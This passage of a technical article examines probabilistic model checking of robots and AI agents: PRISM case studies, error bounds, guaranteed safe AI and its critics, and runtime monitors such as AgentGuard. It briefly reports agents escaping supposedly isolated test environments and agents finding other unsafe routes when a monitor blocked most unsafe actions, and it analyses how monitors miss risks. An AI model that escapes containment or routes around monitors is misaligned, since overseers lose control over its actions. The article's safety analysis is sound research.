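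- It makes an emergency landing: 0.055 to 0.063.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared only the running times of model checking in PRISM and Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by simulating many complete missions. Simulating 10,000 missions takes over two weeks. PRISM built the model in 8 minutes and checked each property in 5 to 14 minutes.

The comparison overstates PRISM's speed advantage, because 10,000 simulated missions would estimate the success probability to within about 0.009, while rounding leaves PRISM's range 0.082 wide. About 460 missions would give an interval as narrow as PRISM's range and take around 15 hours, so PRISM would still be about 40 times faster. However, the paper gives no simulated success rate, so we can't tell whether it would fall within PRISM's range of 0.679 to 0.761. The paper also leaves a proof linking the simulation to the abstract model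 for future work.

### From checking a controller to computing one

Once a model exists, the engineer can leave the controller's choices open and use the model checker to find the policy that best meets the requirement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 publications on applications of PRISM by field and year, and reported a clear shift towards computing policies, especially in robotics. The shift required little new development, since a checker that computes the highest probability of meeting a requirement in an MDP can also output a policy that attains it.

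*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, by Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, computes a policy for the same aircraft, a quadrotor in a laboratory at the University of Glasgow. The fixed controller recharges the battery when its charge falls to a threshold. In the new model, the aircraft may recharge at any time during the search, and PRISM computed the policy with the shortest expected mission time.

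Across six layouts of a 7×4 grid with two objects, the computed policy reduced the expected mission time by 39% to 60%, mainly by recharging whenever the aircraft was close to its base. It also reduced the probability of failure by 42% to 66%. In one layout, the probability of success rose from 0.949 to 0.975.

Both controllers ran only in the model, so these improvements are predictions. They are probably too optimistic, because the objects had fixed positions in the model and the computed policy could time its recharging around objects that a real aircraft would not have found yet.

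Giaquinta and colleagues point out that when the policy also chooses the search path and the objects' positions are fixed, the best search is to fly straight to the objects. They therefore gave each unexplored square a probability of containing an object, equal to the number of objects left divided by the number of unexplored squares. The model then has to record which squares are unexplored, so the number of states grows quickly with the size of the grid. With two objects, the model had 860,689 states on a 4×4 grid and about 150 million on a 6×4 grid.

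Computing a policy creates another difficulty, because an MDP has only one kind of open choice. If the model left both the rounding of durations and the controller's decisions open, PRISM would choose the most favourable rounding too, even though the aircraft cannot control how long its actions take. Giaquinta and colleagues therefore removed the rounding choices, so the computed policies come with a single figure and no range for the uncertainty in the timings. A stochastic game, with one player controlling the aircraft and another its surroundings, would separate the two kinds of choice, but the available tools could not handle models of this size.

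In a follow-up paper, *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis* (2020), Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues developed the detailed simulation and the abstract model together so that engineers could implement the computed controllers.

### Predicting how people will move

A robot that works among people needs a model of their behaviour. In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues started from a model learned from experiments in which people performed tasks in a virtual environment. In their scenario, a person walks along a pavement, avoids obstacles and picks up litter, while a robot tries to cross the same area without occupying the person's square.

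Each state records where the person and the robot are, which way they face, whose turn it is, and which obstacles, pieces of litter and waypoints remain. The robot can move forward or turn by 90 degrees. The person can go left, straight on or right, and the learned model gives each movement a score. The probability of a movement is proportional to e^(score/τ), so a higher τ makes the person more erratic. If two movements score 1 and 0.9 and the third is impossible, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 for τ = 0.05, but 0.55 and 0.45 for τ = 0.5.

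The scores depend on the nearest obstacle, so they are ambiguous when two obstacles are equally near. Junges and colleagues could leave the choice of obstacle open, which produces a stochastic game, or settle it with a fixed rule, which produces an MDP. For an MDP on an 8×8 grid, they computed the probability of crossing without a collision within 10 steps and within 30. One policy achieves 0.92 within 10 steps and 0.93 within 30, while another achieves 0.90 and 0.99. An engineer who accepts the slightly lower probability at 10 steps can therefore reduce the probability of failure at 30 steps from 0.07 to 0.01.

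The game is more conservative because it covers every way of resolving the ambiguity. It was also much slower to solve. Finding a good policy took up to 80 minutes on the 8×8 grids and 70 hours on the smaller of two 11×11 grids.

The most useful results concerned the model of the person. On a 20×20 grid, most of the modelled person's walks took more than 30 steps, because the learned scores reward reaching waypoints but don't penalise walking in circles. The modelled person also often walked off the edge of the grid, which the scores don't account for. Junges and colleagues think it quite likely that the model contradicts what the experimenters observed. The 0.99 probability applies to avoiding a person who walks in wavy lines, so it may be a poor guide to avoiding a real one.

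In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) assumed a model of pedestrians instead of learning one. At every step, the pedestrian's speed along each of two axes is drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second for adults, 1 for elderly people and 3 for children. The thesis gives the resulting average speed as √2 times the standard deviation, which is a jogging pace of 2.8 metres per second for an adult.

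But each step is independent of the last, so the modelled pedestrian mostly jitters around one spot. Its typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of time, whereas someone walking steadily into the path of a car covers a distance proportional to time. Cano Córdoba acknowledges the missing inertia but considers it less important at low speeds.

### Shielding a car in a car park

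Cano Córdoba used this pedestrian model to build a shield for a reinforcement-learning agent that drives a simulated car along a planned path through a car park. The shield can override the agent's pedal commands but not its steering.

The states record the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position, with positions in units of 2 metres and speed in units of 2 metres per second. The car's transition probabilities came from a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular vehicle. Cano Córdoba ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of seven pedal settings and eleven speeds, and used the share of runs that ended at each new speed as the probability of moving to that speed.

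The shield allows an action if the highest probability of avoiding a collision over a fixed number of steps afterwards is at least λ times the highest probability available in the current state. Like other shields that check one step at a time, it does not limit the risk of the whole drive.

Using a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian keeps the models small. The car may take only the actions that all the shields allow. In principle, one pedestrian might require the car to brake while another requires it to accelerate, and the shields' behaviour would then be undefined. This never happened in the experiments.

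The experiments compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, for 20 seconds each. The table shows averages.

| Measure | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Distance to pedestrian (metres) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Use of the brake pedal, 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (metres per second cubed) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

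Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, a standard measure of discomfort. The thesis omits collision counts because the scenarios were designed so that some safety mechanism had to prevent a collision. The figures are therefore more informative about comfort than about safety.

The drop from 19% to 8% over 20 runs is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in jerk and braking are less certain because both varied widely between runs. A manufacturer would presumably keep the emergency brake, so the column for both systems matters most. With both systems, the car used its brake pedal more than with the emergency brake alone. Cano Córdoba suggests that the combination may be too cautious.

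### A trained robot reduced to five states

Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2022), needed only a measure of danger, whereas the shield required a model of the car's movements. They studied a small wheeled robot whose neural network uses distances from a laser sensor to steer it past obstacles to a goal. Their Markov chain has four states for the distance to the nearest obstacle (more than 3 metres, 2 to 3, 1 to 2, or under 1) and a fifth for a crash.

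They estimated the probabilities by sampling 300 runs with noise added to the sensor readings and counting the transitions between the five states. A second, two-state chain ends the mission at each step with probability 1/L, where L is the average number of steps in a mission. PRISM then combined the two chains.

Dong and colleagues checked several properties besides the probability of finishing without a crash. One, which they call robustness, is the probability that the robot still completes its mission once it has reached the most dangerous state short of a crash:

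robustness = P(reaches the most dangerous state and later finishes) / P(reaches the most dangerous state)

Dong and colleagues also computed these properties repeatedly while the network was training. The values fluctuated strongly at first and then settled, but standard training did not improve them. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a robot with a high reward is also dependable. They conclude that developers need training objectives designed for dependability.

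The five states leave out a lot, including the robot's direction of travel. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in the same state whether it is driving towards the wall or alongside it, though the risk is different. The Markov property is therefore doubtful here.

The sample of 300 runs is also small. Dong and colleagues chose this number because the results had stopped changing much, and did not calculate a confidence interval. But an average changes more slowly as runs accumulate, even when it is still some way from the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, 300 independent runs estimate a failure rate to within about 0.08 with 95% confidence.

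The random mission length adds a small bias towards safety. If a robot has a 1% chance of crashing at every step, it survives a mission of exactly 100 steps with probability 0.37. If the mission instead ends at each step with probability 1/100, the robot survives with probability about 0.5, because many missions end early. For low risks, the two probabilities are almost the same.

### An underwater vehicle in Loch Ness

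*Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test of a computed policy. A small autonomous submarine collects data from sensors over acoustic links that carry only hundreds of bits per second. It has no satellite positioning under water, and its position error there can reach 10% to 30% of the distance travelled. It also does not know in advance how much valuable data each sensor holds.

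Budd and colleagues defined each underwater location by the set of sensors within communication range, because the vehicle's coordinates are unknown while it is submerged. The vehicle sends out a signal and identifies its location from the sensors that respond. If it gets lost, it surfaces, obtains a satellite fix, and continues from the nearest surface location. The model for Loch Ness had five sensors, six underwater locations and four surface ones. The full state also includes the data left on each sensor and the time used so far.

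The vehicle's actions are to travel towards another location or download data. For each route, the program ran a navigation simulator many times, with varying currents and steering errors, and tallied where the vehicle ended up and how long it took. A separate model gave the probability of receiving a packet of data at each distance.

The program then computed the policy that collects the most valuable data, on average, within the mission time. It computed this policy before the mission, so the vehicle carried only a table of states and actions and needed very little computing power.

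Budd and colleagues report that the policy outperformed standard hand-designed behaviours in simulation and in Loch Ness. This is good evidence that the model was useful for choosing actions on a real vehicle. It is weaker evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate, since a policy can beat a simple rule even if its model's probabilities are wrong. The trial also measured the value of the collected data, not the risk of an accident. An engineer could add a safety requirement to the same model, but would then need accurate probabilities for rare events such as losing the vehicle.

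### What reached the real world

Two of these five lines of work involved physical robots. Budd and colleagues took their vehicle to Loch Ness, and Dong and colleagues assembled a TurtleBot, a small commercial research robot, in a laboratory with fixed and moving obstacles. The results from Hoffmann and colleagues, Junges and colleagues, and Cano Córdoba come entirely from computers, as do ProbGuard's driving results.

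None of the probabilities given here for these machines comes with a count of how often the outcome occurred in physical runs. Collecting one would be fairly easy for the search aircraft, which should fail in roughly a quarter to a third of its missions, because 100 flights would measure that rate to within about 9 percentage points. A car that should almost never hit anyone would need far more testing. Giaquinta and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability.

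The 2025 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives two examples of robots that used probabilistic model checking in real environments. One is the Loch Ness trial. In the other, published in 2017, mobile robots operated in places such as offices and care homes, and their control software repeatedly solved MDPs as the building's map changed. Model checking helped the robots choose their actions in both projects, but neither example shows that a robot's accident rate matched a prediction.

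Many safety standards use safety integrity levels, which set an acceptable probability or rate of failure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that model checking can help assess whether a system meets one. In an early example, researchers checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and identified the causes of the violations. Most such analyses model component failures as Markov chains. A learned policy is harder to assess this way because its failures depend on the situations it encounters as well as on worn or broken parts.

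An analysis that takes its requirements from a standard has not necessarily been accepted by a regulator. Giaquinta and colleagues mention a study that used non-probabilistic model checking to check controllers for unmanned aircraft against the rules of the Civil Aviation Authority. They write that the lack of tools for proving compliance was preventing regulators from issuing clear certification guidelines. The review's discussion of robots does not mention any regulator or standards body that has accepted an MDP analysis as safety evidence.

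Published cases probably make the method look better than it is. Researchers choose systems small enough to model, and usually test their own controllers against rivals they also chose. They do publish some difficulties, such as the faults that Junges and colleagues found in their model of a walking person, but a team whose model turned out to be useless for its robot has little reason to write a paper about it. The review aims to describe areas in which the method has been particularly successful, so we can't use it to estimate how often the method fails.

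## When the model and the agent differ

An engineer can bound the effect of some mismatches between a model and the real agent, such as slightly wrong probabilities. Other mismatches, such as a transition that nobody thought of, can make the real risk large even though the proven risk is 0, without leaving any sign in the model.

### Wrong probabilities

A model can have the right states and transitions but slightly wrong probabilities. The usual measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If a deletion loses data with probability 0.12 and the model's probability is 0.1, the distance is 0.02.

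Let ε be the largest such distance for any state and action. Fix the agent's policy, and let d(k) be the largest difference, over all states, between the true probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps and the model's. With no steps left the two agree, so d(0) = 0. With k steps left, they can differ because the model is wrong about the next state. This changes the average risk by at most ε, since every risk lies between 0 and 1. They can also differ because the model is wrong about the risk from the next state onwards, by at most d(k − 1). Adding the two errors gives

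d(k) ≤ ε + d(k − 1), and therefore d(H) ≤ Hε.

The computed risk over H steps is off by at most Hε for every policy, so the same bound applies to the highest and lowest risks in the MDP.

An error of 0.001 per step can put the computed risk off by up to 0.1 over 100 steps, so an agent with a computed risk of 0.01 might have a true risk of 0.11. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a closely related bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets a requirement in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about 0.905, so the risk of failing the requirement could be as high as 0.095.

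To keep the error below 0.001 over 100 steps, ε must be at most 0.00001. That is hard to achieve with a model learned from logs, because an engineer would need about 300,000 visits to a state just to show, with 95% confidence, that a transition missing from the log has a probability of at most 0.00001.

The bound assumes that every difference between the model and the agent makes disaster more likely, which is seldom true. The database agent, for example, keeps trying to back up and then deletes. If 60% of backups succeed instead of 80%, ε is 0.2, but the risk is still 0.01 because the agent tries more often. If 3% of backups are unreadable instead of 1%, ε is only 0.02, but the risk triples.

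An engineer can find out which errors matter by multiplying the size of each error by the number of times an average run encounters it. The agent that deletes with probability 0.25 deletes an average of 0.71 times per run after a backup and 0.29 times without one. If deletion after a backup is one percentage point riskier than in the model, the total risk rises by 0.0071. The same error for deletion without a backup raises it by 0.0029. An engineer with time to measure only one of these risks should measure the one after a backup. Tran-Truong and Le derive a similar formula for the probability of success and propose using it to screen changes to an agent, such as a new fallback tool, before running another benchmark.

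Without a step limit, Hε gives no bound. If an agent repeats a loop forever and the model puts the chance of disaster in each round at 0, the computed risk is 0, but a true chance of one in a million per round would make disaster certain eventually.

### Missing transitions

A transition missing from the model also counts towards ε, by as much as its true probability, but nobody can estimate that probability for a transition they haven't thought of.

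Suppose the database agent can also run operating system commands. When the disk is full, it might make room by deleting old files, including the backup it made an hour ago. The model has no state for a missing backup and no action that could lead to one. A model checker can still prove that no policy has a risk above 0.1, but the proof covers only policies that choose among the three listed actions. More capable agents will presumably find more actions that the model doesn't include.

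In several tests in 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems from environments that the testers believed were isolated. No one seems to have published an MDP analysis of those tests. If the testers had written a model beforehand, it would probably have had no transition to an outside system, and a model checker would have calculated the probability of reaching one as exactly 0.

Blocking known unsafe actions may just lead an agent to take others. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding comes from one study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication.

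An engineer can allow for situations the model leaves out by adding a state called "outside the model", marking it unsafe, and giving every action a small probability of leading there. With a probability of 0.001 per step, this adds at most 0.095 to the risk of a 100-step run. This makes the final figure less misleading, but the 0.001 is still a guess.

It is often better to change the agent to fit the model. If the software around the agent executes only the three listed actions, the command line is no longer a problem. The claim that nothing else can happen then depends on that software, which is an ordinary program and much easier to verify than a language model. It also depends on the operating system and hardware underneath.

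### Behaviour that depends on history

Suppose a database agent attempts one backup and then deletes the database whether or not the backup works. Its true risk of losing data is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028.

Now suppose an engineer fits a memoryless chain to this agent by counting its actions in "start". An average run contains one backup attempt and 0.2 deletions from that state, so the chain deletes there with probability 1/6 and backs up with probability 5/6. Its risk x satisfies

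x = 1/6 · 0.1 + 5/6 · (0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2x)

and the solution is again 0.028. The agreement is no accident. The overall risk depends only on how often an average run contains each kind of deletion, and the fitted chain reproduces those averages. Comparing the chain's overall risk with the agent's failure rate would therefore not reveal that anything is wrong.

The error appears only when someone asks about a particular moment in a run:

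| Situation | True risk | Risk in the memoryless chain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the backup attempt | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| After a successful backup | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After a failed backup | 0.1 | 0.028 |

A monitor that uses this chain with a limit of 0.05 never intervenes, even when the agent is about to delete a database that has no backup.

The chain also mispredicts the effects of changes. If better hardware raises the share of successful backups to 95%, the true risk falls to 0.0145, but the chain predicts 0.0257. This is because in the chain the agent still deletes recklessly on a sixth of its visits to "start", while the real agent does so only after a failure.

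In this example, run lengths would reveal the mistake, because the real agent always takes two steps while a sixth of the chain's runs end after one. But timing doesn't always reveal a dependence on history, as Tran-Truong and Le showed with artificial logs.

Adding a second "start" state, used only after a failed backup, restores the correct risks of 0.028 and 0.1. A monitor with a limit of 0.05 would then intervene at the right moment.

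The extra state was easy to add because the engineer knew which fact was missing. An engineer who doesn't know might record the last five steps in full. With 20 possible labels for each step, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible histories. Many never occur, but the log has to contain enough examples of each one that does. Five steps may not be enough, since a language model can react to anything in its context, including an instruction it read fifty steps earlier. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of ProbGuard's results, and mention delayed effects as one way the assumption can fail.

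### Conditions that change after deployment

Even an accurate model describes the agent and its surroundings only as they were when someone built the model. Suppose the disk fills up and the share of successful backups falls from 80% to 50%. The risk for the agent that makes only one attempt nearly doubles, from 0.028 to 0.055, although nobody has changed the agent. The risk for the agent that keeps trying stays at 0.01. An engineer can test such changes in the model before deployment and then monitor the quantities that turn out to affect the risk.

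People also adapt to the agent. A million safe miles are evidence that a self-driving car fails less than about once in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. They add that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift.

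Probabilities can change within a single run as well. An agent might make more mistakes at step 40 than at step 2, for instance because its context has filled up with old output. A chain learned from counts pooled across all steps averages over this difference. Tran-Truong and Le recommend that if a log fails their tests, it should be divided into segments before counting, or its steps described in more detail.

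### Unsafe states that nobody marked

A model with perfect probabilities can still give a useless answer if the wrong states are labelled "unsafe". Suppose the database agent stores its backup on a server that anyone can read. The model moves to "backed-up" and then to "done", and the run counts as a success.

Adding a label would not be enough, because the state "backed-up" covers both private and public copies. The engineer would have to split the state first, and would do so only after thinking of the leak. The Hε bound doesn't help, since it compares the model's probability of reaching a marked state with the true probability of reaching that same state.

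Writing a requirement precisely is also hard. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for language-model agents. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary-language descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Most wrong translations are valid code, so a verifier accepts them and checks the wrong thing. The best models of late 2026 may well do better, but a person still has to check what the formula means.

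Some requirements may have no adequate formal version. Dalrymple and colleagues' example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An engineer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but there is no reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

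As a precaution, the engineer can mark the states known to be acceptable, rather than those known to be unsafe, and treat all others as unsafe. This catches dangers nobody has imagined, provided the model distinguishes them from acceptable states, but it also forbids many harmless states.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, gives an example of a similarly cautious rule. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, a program would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The paper acknowledges that the rule would also reject some useful gene therapies. The rule avoids simulating a whole human body, but it covers only the danger it specifies, so a virus that destroys crops would pass.

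### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They doubt that testing can show that a system meets such standards. They note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an alternative, guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that other people can audit. An MDP, a PCTL formula and a model checker that outputs certificates form a small version of this, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention PCTL as a possible specification language.

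The dispute is mostly about the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that developers using this approach would still have to convince him that the world model is close enough to the real world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes several of its arguments. One is that engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run as designed, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof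 describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If nobody can predict what a person will do, the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. This is how an MDP treats the colleague who might write new records to the database. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point with a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a prediction that can be reliable without being exact.

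This is a good answer to the complaint that models are always simplified, since a sound abstraction is a simplified model that still gives valid bounds. But it doesn't show that anyone can build a sound model of an office, a market or the internet. The essay's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot can beat most human players, but the essay concedes that the simplification has no certified error bound. The example shows that an approximate model can be good enough to win games, which is a much lower standard than a safety guarantee.

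Dalrymple and colleagues also argue from the AI's own abilities. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, its world must be predictable enough to model. This argument seems weak to the extent that attacking and verifying are different tasks. An attacker needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be stored in its weights in a form no person can audit.

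They also argue that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage over an informal judgement that an agent seems safe, because somebody can read the table for the database agent and object that the table omits full disks. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and a proof may give people more confidence in it than it deserves.

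The two sides are closer on some points than they first appear. Dickson would find the claims much more reasonable if they were about rough estimates of failure rates instead of proofs that nothing can go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the approach doesn't promise complete safety and that a proof can establish a bound, such as a risk of at most 1%. It also says the approach suits systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. By that standard, an agent that only adjusts power stations is a much better candidate than one that answers email.

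How quickly people can build good models remains in dispute. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with modelling and specification, which he considers the harder part. He argues that if only a superintelligent AI could do that part, the help would come too late. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and point out gaps, while human experts still write and check it. It opposes full automation because the models would then inherit the AI's mistakes or hidden aims.

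### A change of course

The largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has already changed direction. Dalrymple started the programme, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

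In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the Safeguarded AI programme, since general models would soon have many of the same abilities. The programme would instead build better tools for modelling and proof.

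Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million out of training AI models and into its tools, which it will apply first to cybersecurity.

Neither statement rules out good world models. But the programme now begins with software, where the gap between model and reality is smallest because code largely determines what software does. The evidence is also better there. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took a lot of work, which grew quickly with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes that AI will reduce it.

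Power grids, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve. For scientific models of uncertain systems, such as epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. Consistency is a much weaker claim, and fairly close to what the critics thought was achievable.

Ammann also expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to address Dickson's question about which machine a proof describes, but Ammann still lists the problem among those that need further work.

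### Checking before or during deployment

Koohestani, who developed AgentGuard, draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. A proof made before deployment relies on fixed assumptions about the system, and it may stop being valid once the agent adapts to real conditions. AgentGuard therefore keeps updating its model while the agent runs and repeats the check after each update. Koohestani still considers checks before deployment valuable, but not sufficient on their own.

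How well this works depends on how quickly the model reflects a change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the database agent has made 1,000 backup attempts, 20% of which failed, and the failure rate then jumps to 50%. After another 100 attempts, the failure rate over the whole log has risen only to 22.7%. Checking only the last ten attempts can detect the change much sooner. If an alarm goes off when at least five of them fail, any given ten attempts have a 62% chance of triggering it at the new rate and a 3% chance of triggering it falsely at the old one.

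Rare harms are harder to detect. If the share of unreadable backups rises from 1% to 3%, a hundred deletions will produce about three losses instead of one, which could easily be chance. By the time the monitor has enough evidence of a change, the agent will have lost a lot of data. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime checking cannot prove anything about paths the agent hasn't taken. It works best when a frequent, harmless event, such as a failed backup, gives warning of the harmful one.

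Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also want checks during deployment. Their monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows, and switches to a more cautious system if the two differ. Ammann's 2026 plan includes this kind of monitoring. Supporters therefore disagree with Koohestani mainly about what developers must establish before they start an agent. AgentGuard can begin with an empty model and learn, whereas guaranteed safe AI requires a verified model from the start.

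*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that reduces how much the initial proof must cover. A capable but unproven controller runs the system, with a simple and trustworthy one in reserve. Before each move, a program checks whether the simple controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If it could not, the simple controller takes over. The proof then needs to cover only about two steps ahead while the capable controller is running.

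This rule suits machines that have a safe state to return to, such as a car that can brake. It suits the database agent less well, because a deleted database can't be recovered without a backup. Even a backup has a 1% chance of being unreadable, so a strict version of the rule would never let the agent delete anything. Sending an email or making a payment raises the same difficulty.

Supporters of Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an agent for a short period and shutting it down unless it passes another check. With an error of 0.001 per step, a period of 10 steps allows an error of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for 100 steps. But the error over ten such periods still adds up to 0.1 if every check uses the same model. Repeated checks reduce the total error only if the engineer uses what happened in each period to correct the model before the next one.
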